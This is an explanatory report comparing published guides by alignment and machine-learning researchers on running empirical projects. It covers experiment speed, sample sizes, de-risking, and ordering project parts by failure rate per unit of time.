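# Published advice on running empirical AI alignment research projects

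## Who has published advice on running these projects, and on what experience?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to keep them from doing harm. *Empirical alignment research* is the part of the field that runs experiments on models rather than relying on theory alone. Most of these experiments now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher may test whether a cleverly worded request gets a model to give dangerous instructions, or whether the reasoning a model writes out matches how it reached its answer. Some researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model to study it before it turns up by accident.

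Since 2018, several experienced researchers have published guides, mostly as blog and forum posts, to the decisions involved in running these projects: what to try next, how long an experiment may take, which surprising results deserve a proper test, and when to give up.

### One project, from idea to paper

A hypothetical project, small enough for one person, illustrates when a researcher has to make decisions. A researcher notices that a chatbot gave a correct answer, then apologised and switched to a wrong one when the user mildly objected. She wonders how often this happens and whether an easy fix would stop it.

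She spends an afternoon typing thirty arithmetic and geography questions into a chat window and objecting to every right answer. The model changes its answer more often on arithmetic, which she did not expect, so she tries objections that include a fake reason. Each round is one pass through a *feedback loop*, the cycle of having an idea, running an experiment, and deciding what to do next. She is in the *exploratory phase*, the part of a project spent looking for questions and hypotheses, so she has not yet made a claim that a result could disprove.

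By the end of the week she has a possible fix. A second model would read the user's objection, judge whether it is sound and, if it is not, warn the chatbot not to give in. Building a good judge would take her a month, so she first does some *de-risking*, which means quickly testing whether a part of the project can work before building the whole. She uses the answer key in place of the judge, so that the warning appears exactly when the objection is wrong. A real product would have no answer key, but the test estimates the *ceiling*, the best performance the system could reach. If the chatbot still gives in 40% of the time with a perfect judge, she has learned in a day that improving the judge won't make the plan work.

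Suppose instead that caving falls from 50% to 10%. She still needs a *baseline*, a simple or existing method that her new one must beat for its result to mean anything. Hers is one extra sentence in the chatbot's instructions, telling it to change an answer only for a good reason. A month of work can gain at most two percentage points if that sentence alone cuts caving to 12%, but up to 25 if it cuts caving only to 35%. She gives herself two more weeks for a *sprint*, a short fixed period of work that ends with a decision to continue, change or stop.

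During the sprint she tries four wordings of the objection, three chatbots and two ways of counting a changed answer. That makes 24 combinations, and the fix looks superb in one of them. Her problem is *forking paths*, the many choices of prompt, metric, model or subset that let chance produce a striking result. If the fix did nothing, and each combination were an independent test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she would have about a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴) of seeing at least one false alarm.

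So she moves to the *confirmatory phase*, which tests a stated hypothesis with evidence that could show it is false. She writes down one chatbot, one way of counting and one prediction, that the judge will cut caving by at least ten points more than the extra sentence does. Recording the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the data that will test them is called *preregistration*. Then she runs the test once on her *held-out data*, 500 questions that she set aside on the first day and hasn't touched since.

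The prediction holds. In the *write-up phase* she turns her findings into claims with evidence a sceptical reader can check. While drafting, she notices that a chatbot that never gives way would also score well on her test, so she goes back and measures whether the chatbot she is studying still gives way when the user is right.

### The guides and their authors

Two of the guides are about machine learning in general and predate ChatGPT. *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020) is addressed to newcomers to the field. Schulman wrote it in December 2017 for a fellowship programme at OpenAI and put it on his website in January 2020. He says he had kept a research notebook through five years of graduate school and two years at OpenAI. His best-known work from those years is on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does well. His examples mostly involve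 robots, including one that ties knots in rope and a simulated humanoid that learns to run. The essay covers which problem to choose and how to stay with it long enough to make progress.

Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018) covers a narrower question, the order in which to do the parts of a project when any of them may fail. His examples come from machine learning and mathematics, including proofs. He is the only author in this group who gives before-and-after figures for his own output. He made little progress for over a year, then completed a project every four months on average after changing his method. He grants that other changes contributed, but still expects the method to at least double the productivity of readers who do not already work in a similar way. The example above uses "de-risking", "baseline" and "ceiling" in his sense.

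Six years later, Perez (2024) quotes Steinhardt's principle in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* and observes that a researcher working with language models can sometimes settle a doubt with one chat message. Perez works at the AI company Anthropic and also supervises outside researchers, many of them through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with mentors. His guide, published on 29 February 2024, collects advice he had already given to such researchers. He writes that after five years of research he had only recently begun to meet some of the standards he sets, and that six months in he was actively bad at implementing ideas quickly. The guide leaves out how to choose a project, which he treats as a separate matter and discusses with Mikita Balesni of the safety organisation Apollo Research and Henry Sleight in *How I select alignment research projects*.

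Hughes and Perez published a companion piece about tools, *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, on 20 January 2025. John Hughes, who wrote most of it, had been a MATS mentee in the summer of 2023 and was by then an independent researcher working with Perez. They wrote it for new researchers, such as those about to start at MATS. Much of it covers code editors and software packages, and it comes with two public code repositories. The part relevant to this report discusses how carefully to build an experiment at different points in a project.

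Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind works on *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings, and had supervised more than 20 papers when he began a four-part sequence in 2025. The first part, *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides a project into stages. The next two cover mindsets and research taste, meaning the intuition for what good research looks like, and the last is *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. Nanda wrote for people in interpretability, but he hopes the advice will be useful in any empirical science with short feedback loops. He credits a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as co-author of the first part, having given it many of his old blog posts and a long voice memo.

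Two shorter guides appeared in 2026. In *My most common advice for junior researchers*, posted on 2 April, LawrenceC (2026) recommends one habit, quickly checking that an idea or a dataset makes basic sense. The advice comes from supervising junior collaborators and from first-hand mishaps, including a project in which the models' reasoning mode was accidentally off. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* (2026) describes how one researcher works with a *research agent*, an AI system that writes code, runs experiments and reports results with little human intervention. The researcher developed these practices mostly by trial and error, largely with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, and warns that later models may call for different ones.

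All of these authors generalise from their own work and the work they have supervised. *A model of research skill* draws on somewhat more, since its author also held structured interviews with three researchers and read many blog posts. One of those researchers was Nanda, and Perez builds on Steinhardt, so agreement among the guides is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Newcomers read these guides, and MAIA, a student group at MIT, recommends Schulman's essay, Steinhardt's and the last part of Nanda's sequence in *Week 8* of its course on AI safety.

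### What each guide covers

The authors use their own names for the phases of a project. Nanda's correspond closely to the terms above. His "exploration" is the exploratory phase, his "understanding" the confirmatory phase and his "distillation" the write-up phase. He also has an earlier "ideation" stage for choosing the problem. Perez divides a project into exploratory, "execution" and writing phases. His execution phase takes up most of the project and corresponds only loosely to the confirmatory phase, because he describes it as a steady rhythm of experiments and does not ask for a stated hypothesis.

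Steinhardt separates "de-risking mode", in which a researcher finds out whether a problem is feasible, from "execution mode", in which the researcher assumes it is and solves it. Hughes and Perez use similar terms, "de-risk mode" and "extended project mode", but their distinction is about how much engineering care the code deserves. A researcher in their de-risk mode is usually exploring, but can also test a hypothesis properly in a rough notebook (a document that mixes code with its results).

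| Guide | Kind of research | Typical length of an experiment | Decisions it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Machine learning and mathematics | None given; he advises splitting tasks into pieces of 20 minutes to 2 hours | Which part to do first; when to rule out an approach |
| Schulman | Machine learning, mainly reinforcement learning | None given; he reviews his notes every week or two | Which problem to choose; when to switch to another |
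| Perez | Experiments on language models, without interpretability | From one chat message to about 16 hours | What to try first; how long a run may take; what to run next; when to switch; how to write up |
| Hughes and Perez | Experiments on language models | None given; from a quick notebook test to an overnight run | Whether an experiment is worth running; when to move from rough to careful code |
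| Nanda | Interpretability | Often minutes or seconds | When to move between phases; which experiment to run; when and how to write up |
| LawrenceC | Language models, with some theory | About five minutes for a check | What to check before going further |
| *Tips on leveraging AI* | Empirical research with AI agents | None given; long enough to do something else meanwhile | What to hand to an agent; how much of its work to verify; what to write up |

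### Why the setting matters

Perez says at the outset that his criteria for a successful collaborator apply to highly experimental work on language models, "excluding interpretability", and he offers his workflow to interpretability researchers only as an illustration of how to prioritise. In a comment under the Hughes and Perez post, Nanda wrote that he had passed it on to the people he mentors, but that not all of it transfers to interpretability. There, he said, the time between experiments is often a few minutes or even seconds, and almost an entire project often stays in de-risk mode.

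The gap comes from how much computing each experiment needs. Measuring how a language model behaves can take a night, because a researcher may need to collect thousands of answers from a large model and have a second model grade them, or retrain the model on new examples. Nanda uses the example of whether a chat model stores a summary of the user's message at the special marker that ends it. To test this, by contrast, a researcher can load the model once and then run each trial in seconds, overwriting the model's internal numbers at that marker and seeing whether the reply gets worse.

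With 16-hour runs, a researcher gets one result a day from each line of experiments. With three-minute runs, 160 fit in an eight-hour day, far more than anyone could think about, so the researcher's attention limits progress instead of machine time. Perez's advice to keep an experiment running nearly around the clock therefore makes good sense when runs are slow but hardly any when they take minutes, and he makes an exception for experiments that finish very quickly.

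Advice on careful engineering also seems to conflict, largely because a bug wastes more time on some projects than on others. Hughes and Perez recommend code review once a project grows, because one bug can mean rerunning days or weeks of experiments. When a rerun takes three minutes, a rough notebook may be enough for the whole project.

The subfield is only a rough guide to which case applies, and the length of the experiment is a better one. Some interpretability projects train a new model to help interpret an existing one, which can take days, while Perez's own projects begin with chat messages that take seconds.

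The settings also differ in who steers the project. When Perez judges a collaborator, he gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and only 20% to steering the project. He explains that with junior people he often does the steering himself. Someone who works alone, with no supervisor to pick the question, can't use those weights unchanged. Schulman, by contrast, expects his readers to develop their own goal and pursue it for a long time.

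This probably explains part of their disagreement about abandoning projects. Schulman thinks researchers switch too often, while Perez is relaxed about switching. Schulman worked on methods that could show no promising results until every detail was right. Perez was writing when each new generation of language models left much unexplored, so another promising project was easy to find. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since both describe experiments with unpredictable outcomes but draw opposite lessons about how long to persist.

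## How quickly should an experiment give an answer?

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez gives a 70% weight to getting ideas to work quickly: 45% for speed of implementation and 25% for the ability to get things to work, which includes finding out why a method fails and fixing it. A collaborator who does very well on speed discusses an idea with him one day, tells him the next day whether it worked, and brings more results to a weekly meeting than they can cover in an hour.

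He argues that researchers usually have many reasonable ideas and can't tell which will work, so the first success may be the fifth or the twentieth thing they try. If each idea independently has a 10% chance of working, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and fifty give 99.5%. Real odds improve more slowly because ideas within one project tend to share assumptions and fail together. More attempts also create more chances for a false positive, so a result found this way still needs a proper test.

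### From a chat message to reinforcement learning

When Perez wants a model to do something new, he tries versions of the idea in a fixed order and skips a step only for a very strong reason. For the researcher in the earlier example, who wants a chatbot to stop abandoning right answers, the order would look like this:

1. She sends 10 to 100 messages to several chatbots, with an instruction to keep to correct answers, and rewrites the instruction whenever she sees a mistake. She needs no code and no data.
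2. She writes between one and ten sample conversations by hand and adds them to the prompt. This takes longer, because she has to decide exactly what a good reply looks like.
3. She finds a source of labelled examples and fits as many as she can into the prompt. Now she needs a dataset that she trusts, and she pays for a long prompt with every question.
4. She tries *best-of-N sampling*, in which the chatbot writes N replies to each question and a second model picks the best. Perez considers 8 replies all right and 100 great. She needs a reliable scorer and many times more replies, but she still doesn't train anything.
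5. She tries *supervised fine-tuning*, which means training the chatbot further on examples of good replies. Besides the training run itself, she has to find suitable settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training changes the model. A bad setting can make a good idea look like a failure.
6. She uses reinforcement learning, with the scorer from best-of-N supplying the rewards. It shares the difficulties of fine-tuning, takes longer and needs more complicated code. Perez generally treats it as a last resort.

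Trying best-of-100 before reinforcement learning saves more of the researcher's time than the computer's. Best-of-100 discards 99 of every 100 replies, which would be expensive in a product, but an experiment with it may take an afternoon. Perez reports that it often scores about as well as reinforcement learning, or better. It also helps the researcher spot a bad scorer early. If the highest-scoring replies are merely stubborn, she learns that reinforcement learning would have trained the chatbot to be stubborn. A commenter on Hughes and Perez's post similarly puts examples in a prompt to get a sense of what training on them would do.

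Success at a quick step is more informative than failure, because a prompt that stops the caving shows that the chatbot can hold its ground, while a failed prompt may only mean that the chatbot needs training. The same commenter advises fine-tuning on at least 1,000 examples before giving up, because smaller runs reveal little. Some alignment questions are about training itself, such as whether reinforcement learning makes a model's written reasoning less honest. Prompting can't answer that question, but researchers can still use it to check the test questions and the scorer before starting the slower training run.

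### One result a night

Perez keeps experiments he repeats often to about 16 hours. A run that starts at 6 p.m. finishes at 10 a.m., leaving the researcher the day to read the result, choose the next experiment and write the code for it. AI agents can shorten the coding but not the run. Over 50 working days, this loop gives 50 successive results, compared with ten if each experiment takes a week.

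Running ten experiments in parallel each week would produce 100 results in the same ten weeks, but the researcher would still have only ten chances to use one set of results to choose the next experiments.

The exact limit depends on the working day. A 20-hour run started at 6 p.m. ends at 2 p.m. the next day, which leaves four hours to prepare the next one. That is tight but possible. A 30-hour run started at 6 p.m. on Monday ends at midnight on Tuesday, so the next can't start until Wednesday evening. At that pace, 50 working days give only 25 results. A run started on Friday evening can take 64 hours without using up any working time. Perez thinks runs of more than 16 hours are almost never worth it, except for experiments that can't be redesigned to be shorter.

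He suggests several ways to shorten a run, including a smaller model, fewer passes through the training data, shorter prompts and shorter replies. These all change the experiment. For instance, if only large models show the behaviour under study, a quick negative result on a small model is misleading. Testing on fewer examples makes the results less precise, but a researcher can calculate the loss of precision in advance.

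### How many test examples are enough?

Perez suggests cutting a large test set to 1,000 examples or even 300. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the researcher tests it on *n* randomly chosen examples, the 95% margin of error is approximately 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is widest at 50% accuracy, where it is ±3.1 percentage points with 1,000 examples and ±5.7 with 300. Because the margin depends on the square root of *n*, going from 10,000 examples to 1,000 makes it only about three times as wide, while saving 90% of the testing time.

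Those margins apply to a single score, but most experiments compare two. If each method gets its own random set of questions, the margin on the difference is about 1.4 times as wide. A researcher would miss a true difference exactly that large about half the time, so the difference must be larger than the margin to be detected reliably. The table shows what each test size can detect when accuracy is near 50%.

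| Examples per method | Margin on one score | Margin on the difference | Difference detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | ±5.7 points | ±8.0 points | About 11 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points | About 6 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±1.4 points | About 2 points |

A test with 300 examples is enough to show whether a fix cuts caving from 50% to 10%, but distinguishing a method that leaves 10% caving from one that leaves 12% would take about 3,800 questions per method. A difference that small rarely matters early in a project, but it matters at the end if the paper claims that one good method beats another.

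A researcher can compare two methods more precisely on a small test set by giving both the same questions. Questions on which both succeed or both fail then add no noise to the comparison. If the methods differ on 10% of the questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores falls to about ±3.6 points with 300 examples and ±2.0 with 1,000.

Perez bases the figure of 300 examples on experiments for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In some of those experiments, 300 was the smallest number that gave clean trends. A trend across model sizes draws on several scores, so 300 examples may be too few for comparing just two methods. The examples also have to be chosen at random. The commenter under Hughes and Perez's post warns that some datasets come unshuffled, in which case the first 300 examples may differ from the rest.

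### Information per unit of time

Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, gives a more general rule for choosing experiments by how much information they yield per unit of time. He argues that researchers usually start a project confused and need many rounds of feedback to resolve the confusion. Each round depends on the one before, so the rounds can't run in parallel and should be as short as possible. He would run a rough experiment that shows "signs of life" before one that takes weeks to settle the question.

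Information theory can show what Nanda's rule implies, though Nanda doesn't give a formula. If a researcher starts at 50–50 on a yes-or-no question, a certain answer is worth one bit of information. A one-day test that is right 80% of the time is worth about 0.28 bits. A five-day test that is right 99% of the time is worth about 0.92 bits, or 0.18 per day. The one-day test yields about 50% more information per day, so the researcher should usually start with it.

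The researcher shouldn't necessarily stay with the quick test. If she repeats it on five days and goes with the majority, she will be right about 94% of the time, compared with 99% for the slow test. Even the 94% figure assumes that errors are independent across the five runs, and they often aren't. A bug or a badly worded prompt will probably make the test wrong in the same way every time.

This fits the limits Nanda puts on his own rule. He considers the rule especially important in the exploratory phase, when a researcher can predict an experiment's length much better than its usefulness. By the write-up phase, she may know enough to spend a long time on one conclusive experiment.

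Nanda uses "moving fast" to mean something broader than working long hours or cutting corners. He suggests logging how one spends the day and looking for waste, such as a tedious task that a short script could do. He also recommends flexible tools, even when they make a particular experiment less efficient, because they shorten the time from a new idea to its result. Finally, he asks how a researcher could find out as quickly as possible that a direction is doomed, which is closely related to Steinhardt's advice on which part to test first.

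For Nanda, moving fast also involves acting without knowing the right next step. He trained as a pure mathematician and says he has struggled with this. He separates deciding from doing, so that a researcher can carry out a plan without constantly wondering whether it is the best one. He recommends checking priorities at least once a day, with a longer review every week.

He also takes seriously the objection that speed makes people sloppy and that the resulting bugs waste more time than the speed saves. He calls this a hard balance and mostly recommends experimenting to find it, which gives little guidance. More usefully, he observes that choosing better experiments saves time without any loss of care.

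### The case for patience

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, gave nearly the opposite advice about training neural networks. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), he wrote that a "fast and furious" approach doesn't work, and that in his experience patience and attention to detail are the qualities that correlate most strongly with success.

His reason is that training fails silently. Ordinary software often stops with an error message when there is a mistake, but a network trained with a mistake usually still learns, only a little worse than it should. In one of his examples, a programmer mirrors some of the training images for variety but forgets to mirror their labels. The network can still do quite well, because it learns to recognise mirrored images and reverse its answers for them. In another, a model meant to predict the next item in a sequence accidentally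 receives that item as input.

Karpathy builds from simple to complex. He first spends several hours looking through thousands of training examples, which is how he once discovered duplicates in his data. Then he sets up the whole process of training and testing with a model so simple that he is unlikely to get it wrong. After that, he adds one complication at a time, predicts its effect, and investigates if the prediction is wrong.

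Most of his checks take very little time. He trains the network on as few as two examples and confirms that it can learn them perfectly, because failure would mean there is a bug. He replaces the real inputs with blanks and confirms that performance gets worse. He also checks the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, before training starts. A network that is guessing among *n* equally likely answers should have a loss of ln *n*, which is 0.69 for two answers and 2.30 for ten. Perez recommends a similar check after fine-tuning, when the loss on test examples should be below the value for guessing.

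So Karpathy has nothing against short experiments. He objects to running a long one before the short ones have shown that the code works.

Karpathy and Perez disagree about how much test data to use. When Karpathy tracks the loss on test data, he uses the entire test set, even a large one, and accepts the delay to get a correct result. The two are looking for effects of different sizes. Perez wants to know whether an idea works well enough to pursue, and a few hundred examples can usually answer that. Karpathy is looking for mistakes that make a model slightly worse. Reliably detecting a bug that lowers accuracy by two points would take about 10,000 examples per version, and with 300 the bug would almost certainly go unnoticed.

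Matthew Rahtz had a similar experience in an alignment-related side project, described in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018). He tried to rebuild a system from OpenAI and DeepMind that learned from human judgements of its behaviour. He expected this to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took about eight. Getting the system to work in even a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version.

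One bug held him up for a couple of months. He had forgotten to rescale some of the data in one part of the system, but the obvious thing to check, the accuracy of the part that received the data, looked fine. He eventually found the problem by following up a small inconsistency. He missed another bug for several months because he ignored a slight but steady fall in the program's speed.

Rahtz was used to programming tasks that gave feedback in seconds or minutes, so trying the first idea that came to mind was faster than considering every possibility. When he kept this habit with runs of up to ten hours, each guess took him a day, and a week could pass without progress. He calls the switch to "experimenting a little and thinking a lot" a key turnaround in his productivity. He would spend half an hour or an hour listing possible causes and working out which evidence would tell them apart,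 and sometimes he thought for several days without starting a run.

He also began to keep a detailed log, in which he wrote down the question each run should answer. Before starting a run, he asked himself how surprised he would be if it failed. If he wouldn't be very surprised, he imagined that it had failed, asked what had probably gone wrong, and fixed that first.

### Does the length of a run explain the disagreement?

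Rahtz thought that longer runs justify more thought before each one, and for debugging the arithmetic supports this. An hour of thought that avoids a ten-hour run saves the researcher nine hours, but an hour that avoids a three-minute run loses 57 minutes.

The length of runs can't fully explain the difference, because Perez accepts runs of up to 16 hours and still wants many of them. Access to computers explains part of the rest. Rahtz spent about $850 on rented computing time for his project, and trying several fixes at once would have cost more. Perez expects collaborators to run other experiments while they wait. Hughes and Perez suggest sending overnight jobs to OpenAI's and Anthropic's batch services, which charge less for answers that aren't needed immediately.

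A more important difference is how far a researcher can trust a single result. Someone who reads a chatbot's replies can often see at once that it misunderstood the question, but a failed training run may look the same whether the cause was the idea, the settings, the code or bad luck. Near the end of his project, Rahtz ran settings that had worked before three more times, with different random starting points, and only one run succeeded. Settings that work one time in three will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so a researcher who tries each idea only once will discard many good ones. More test examples wouldn't help, because they reduce the uncertainty about one trained model but not the variation between training runs.

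Perez's order of attempts saves time, and it also postpones training, where silent and random failures are most common, until the researcher has exhausted prompting. Prompting experiments can fail silently too, as in LawrenceC's project, where the models' reasoning mode was accidentally switched off, but reading a sample of the outputs gives a researcher a better chance of noticing.

The advice on what to do before a long run is fairly consistent. Hughes and Perez ask themselves what result they expect, whether it would be useful to know, and whether they are changing too many things at once. Karpathy and Rahtz ask much the same. A researcher who runs experiments overnight can work through these questions during the day, along with Karpathy's checks on a tiny version of the experiment, and still start a run that evening.

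### Evidence from grants and start-ups

Apart from personal experience, the closest thing to large-scale evidence concerns much slower attempts. *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied what happens between repeated failures. The science data cover 776,721 applications by 139,091 researchers for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, from 1985 to 2015. The business data cover 58,111 start-ups with venture funding and the 253,579 people involved. A start-up counted as a failure unless it went public or sold for a high price within five years of its first investment. The third dataset, on terrorist attacks, has little bearing on research projects.

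The team compared people who eventually succeeded with people who failed and then made no further attempt for at least five years. Both groups had failed a similar number of times. In the successful group, the gap between one failure and the next tended to shrink, roughly in proportion to *n*^−γ, where *n* is the number of failures so far. For grants, γ was about 0.35, so the gap fell by around 22% each time the number of failures doubled. The unsuccessful group showed no such trend. A simple statistical model could predict who would eventually get a grant from the timing of the first three failures alone. Given one person from each group, it would rank the successful one higher almost 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

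Scientific American's *Failure Found to Be an “Essential Prerequisite” for Success* concluded that "the faster you fail, the better your chances of success". Yin and colleagues' proposed explanation doesn't support hurrying for its own sake. In their mathematical model, an attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each part, a person either reuses the best version from the last *k* attempts or makes a new one, which takes time and may turn out worse. The better the old version, the more likely the person is to keep it.

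The model has a threshold for how many past attempts people draw on. People below it keep losing good versions and soon stop improving, while those above it keep more and more of what works. Their attempts get better and also quicker, because less needs redoing. In this account, the shrinking gap between attempts is a sign of learning and doesn't cause the success. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019), a preprint with nearly the same title, notes that people below the threshold work no less than those above it and make more changes, many of them to parts that were already good.

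The researchers could test this explanation only in part, because they didn't have enough data on unsuccessful applicants. Among successful applicants, the number of new medical terms in each proposal fell in a pattern similar to the gaps between failures, as it should if they were reusing more.

Yin and colleagues also didn't randomly assign people to try again sooner, so the correlation has other possible explanations. Applicants who narrowly miss a grant have good reason to reapply quickly with few changes. People who are losing interest may slow down before they give up, in which case the slowing doesn't cause the failure. The two groups' first attempts were of similar quality, and the pattern held when the researchers left out revised applications. Both findings weaken the idea that the successful applicants simply started closer to success, but neither rules out a difference in motivation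 or resources. The researchers thought it less likely that the unsuccessful group was putting its effort elsewhere, since the pattern appeared in three very different fields.

Grant applications are also months or years apart, and a funding panel judges each one. An overnight experiment on a language model has a different kind of outcome, since even a "failed" one may give the researcher the information they needed. If the mechanism carries over, it is a reason to keep the parts of an experiment that work and change one thing at a time, as Karpathy recommends. A researcher who starts over every morning could produce 50 results in 50 days and learn little from most of them.

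## Which part of the project should be tested first?

An empirical project usually has several parts that all have to work. A researcher who finishes three of four parts and then finds that the last is impossible has usually wasted most of her time. The order in which she tests the parts affects how soon she discovers that one doesn't work, though it doesn't change the chance that they all do.

In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt says he used to do the easiest parts first, which is tempting because it gives quick progress and a warm-up for the harder work. But he would often hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan, including the parts he had finished. For example, he might spend a while making sure an algorithm had the statistical properties he wanted, then realise it wasn't flexible enough for realistic use.

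Doing the hardest part first may be better, but "hardest" can mean either most likely to fail or most time-consuming. Steinhardt compares a tricky calculation of a familiar kind, which takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, with a task he has never tried before, which takes 2 hours and has a 65% chance. Starting with the unfamiliar task saves 12 hours of calculation 35% of the time, or 4.2 hours on average. Starting with the calculation saves 2 hours 10% of the time, or 12 minutes on average.

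Steinhardt recommends doing the parts of a project in order of how much information they give per unit of time, starting with the highest. Nanda gives much the same rule for choosing between experiments, but Steinhardt also shows how to calculate this rate.

### Time saved and failure rate

Steinhardt's main example has an easy part, which takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard part, which takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. He first compares the *expected time saved*. If the researcher does the easy part first and it fails, she avoids the 240-minute hard part. That happens 10% of the time, so she saves 24 minutes on average. If she does the hard part first, she avoids the 30-minute easy part 60% of the time and saves 18 minutes on average. She should therefore start with the easy part, but the margin is small. If the hard part took 2 hours, or the easy part had a 95%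 chance of success, she should start with the hard part.

His other method compares *failure rates*. It assumes that failure is equally likely in every minute of the work. If a part takes time *t* and has probability *p* of success, its failure rate is −ln(*p*)/*t*. The easy part has a rate of 0.21 per hour and the hard part 0.23, so by this method the hard part should go first.

The order reverses because the two methods differ on when the researcher discovers a failure. The time-saved method assumes she learns the outcome only at the end, so a 4-hour task that fails always takes her the full 4 hours. The other method assumes a constant failure rate, so she often hits the problem early and spends about 157 minutes on the hard part on average, a third less than the full 4 hours. The easy part rarely fails, so its average falls only from 30 minutes to 28.

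In both cases, the rule is to divide a part's chance of failure by the average time the researcher will spend on it. If failure shows only at the end, that time is *t*, and the ratio is (1 − *p*)/*t*. If failure can happen at any moment, the ratio is −ln(*p*)/*t*. As a practical version, Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time* suggests estimating how long it would take to discover a serious obstacle instead of how long it would take to finish. Its author disowned the post in 2023 because he no longer thought that ideas from investing suit career decisions, but his objection doesn't affect this suggestion.

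Steinhardt says that both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong. The constant rate seems to suit mathematics better, since a counterexample can turn up at any time. Training a model is often closer to the case where failure shows only at the end, because a run that will fail may look normal until the researcher tests the result. In his example, the better order saves just 6 minutes out of about 250 if failure shows only at the end, and less than 2 minutes out of about 170 if it can happen at any time.

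### Sorting any number of parts

With the time-saved method, a researcher can find the best order by sorting the parts by (1 − *p*)/*t*, the probability of failure divided by the time required, from highest to lowest. This works as long as the parts succeed or fail independently and a part's failure shows only at its end. Steinhardt prefers the failure-rate method for larger projects because he mistakenly believes that the time-saved method requires comparing every possible order, which would mean 3,628,800 orders for ten parts. Commoncog repeats this mistake.

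To see why, take any two parts, A and B, that come one after the other. Swapping them doesn't change the time spent on earlier parts. It doesn't change the chance of reaching the later parts either, because A and B both have to succeed in any case. Only the time spent on the pair changes:

- With A first, the researcher spends *t*_A, and then spends *t*_B if A succeeds, so the average is *t*_A + *p*_A*t*_B.
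- With B first, the average is *t*_B + *p*_B*t*_A.

Algebra shows that A should go first whenever (1 − *p*_A)/*t*_A is greater than (1 − *p*_B)/*t*_B. Any order not sorted this way contains at least one neighbouring pair that the researcher can swap to save time. She can keep swapping until the list is sorted, and no other order will do better.

Operations researchers call this the least cost testing sequence problem. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, describes a version in which a manufactured item has to pass a series of tests and inspection stops at the first failure. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews two decades of work on such problems and gives the rule as running the test with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of failure first, which produces the same order.

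The review also covers cases where simple sorting no longer works, such as when outcomes depend on each other or when some tests have to come before others. Both problems are NP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of tests grows, although a fast method exists for certain simple patterns of ordering constraints. *R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* (De Reyck and Leus, 2008) reaches a similar result for projects that end as soon as one activity fails. No known fast method maximises the expected value of such projects when later costs and payoffs count for less.

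Finding the best order for five parts is easy, since a computer can check all 120 orders immediately. Estimating the probabilities is harder, especially when the parts' results are related. For example, a model that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one too. The researcher should therefore revise her estimates after each result instead of fixing the whole order on the first day.

The sorting rule also changes when the researcher needs only one of several alternatives to work. Applied to time, Ünlüyurt's rule for this case is to try the alternatives in order of time divided by probability of *success*, lowest first. Suppose that prompting would take one day and work 30% of the time, while fine-tuning would take ten days and work 60% of the time. Starting with prompting takes 8 days on average, compared with 10.4 for starting with fine-tuning. This supports Perez's habit of trying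 prompts before training. A researcher should therefore look for likely successes when she is choosing among ways to do one part of a project, even though she should look for likely failures when ordering the necessary parts.

### An invented example

The following project and its numbers are invented. A researcher suspects that a chatbot presents its guesses as knowledge, and she wants to train it to say when it is guessing. She needs to build a dataset of questions with verified answers, check that her suspicion is right, and get her training method to work. She can do these three parts in any order, because she can develop the method on public data and on a small model that she has deliberately given the same flaw.

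| Part | Time | Chance of success | Chance of failure per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dataset | 5 days | 95% | 0.01 |
| Check that the behaviour exists | Half a day | 50% | 1.00 |
| Get the training method to work | 10 days | 40% | 0.06 |

The obvious order follows the pipeline, from data to measurement to training. The next table compares this order with some alternatives. Each calculation assumes that the researcher starts a part only if all the earlier parts have succeeded.

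| Order | Calculation | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, behaviour, method | 5 + 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.475 × 10 | 10.2 days |
| Likeliest failure first: method, behaviour, dataset | 10 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 | 11.2 days |
| Highest failure per day first: behaviour, method, dataset | 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 | 6.5 days |

Starting with the likeliest failure is even worse than following the pipeline, because the researcher spends ten days on the first test. In the best order, she first spends half a day on the behaviour check, and half the time she can stop there. If she had no public data and had to build the dataset before the training method, the best order would take 7.75 days on average.

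The chance that everything works is 19% regardless of the order. If she replaces each failed project with a similar one, she needs an average of 6.5/0.19 = 34.2 days per success.

Now suppose she can run a one-day pilot of the training method, using a crude version on a small model. The pilot catches 80% of the methods that would fail and never rejects one that would work. If she runs it straight after the behaviour check, the expected time falls to 4.6 days and the time per success falls to 24.2 days.

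Real pilots also reject some methods that would have worked. If this one rejects 20% of those, the expected time falls further, to 4.0 days, but only because she gives up more often. Her chance of success drops from 19% to 15.2%, and the time per success rises to 26.3 days, which is still much less than the 34.2 days with no pilot. In this example, the pilot is worth running as long as it rejects fewer than about 54% of the methods that would have worked.

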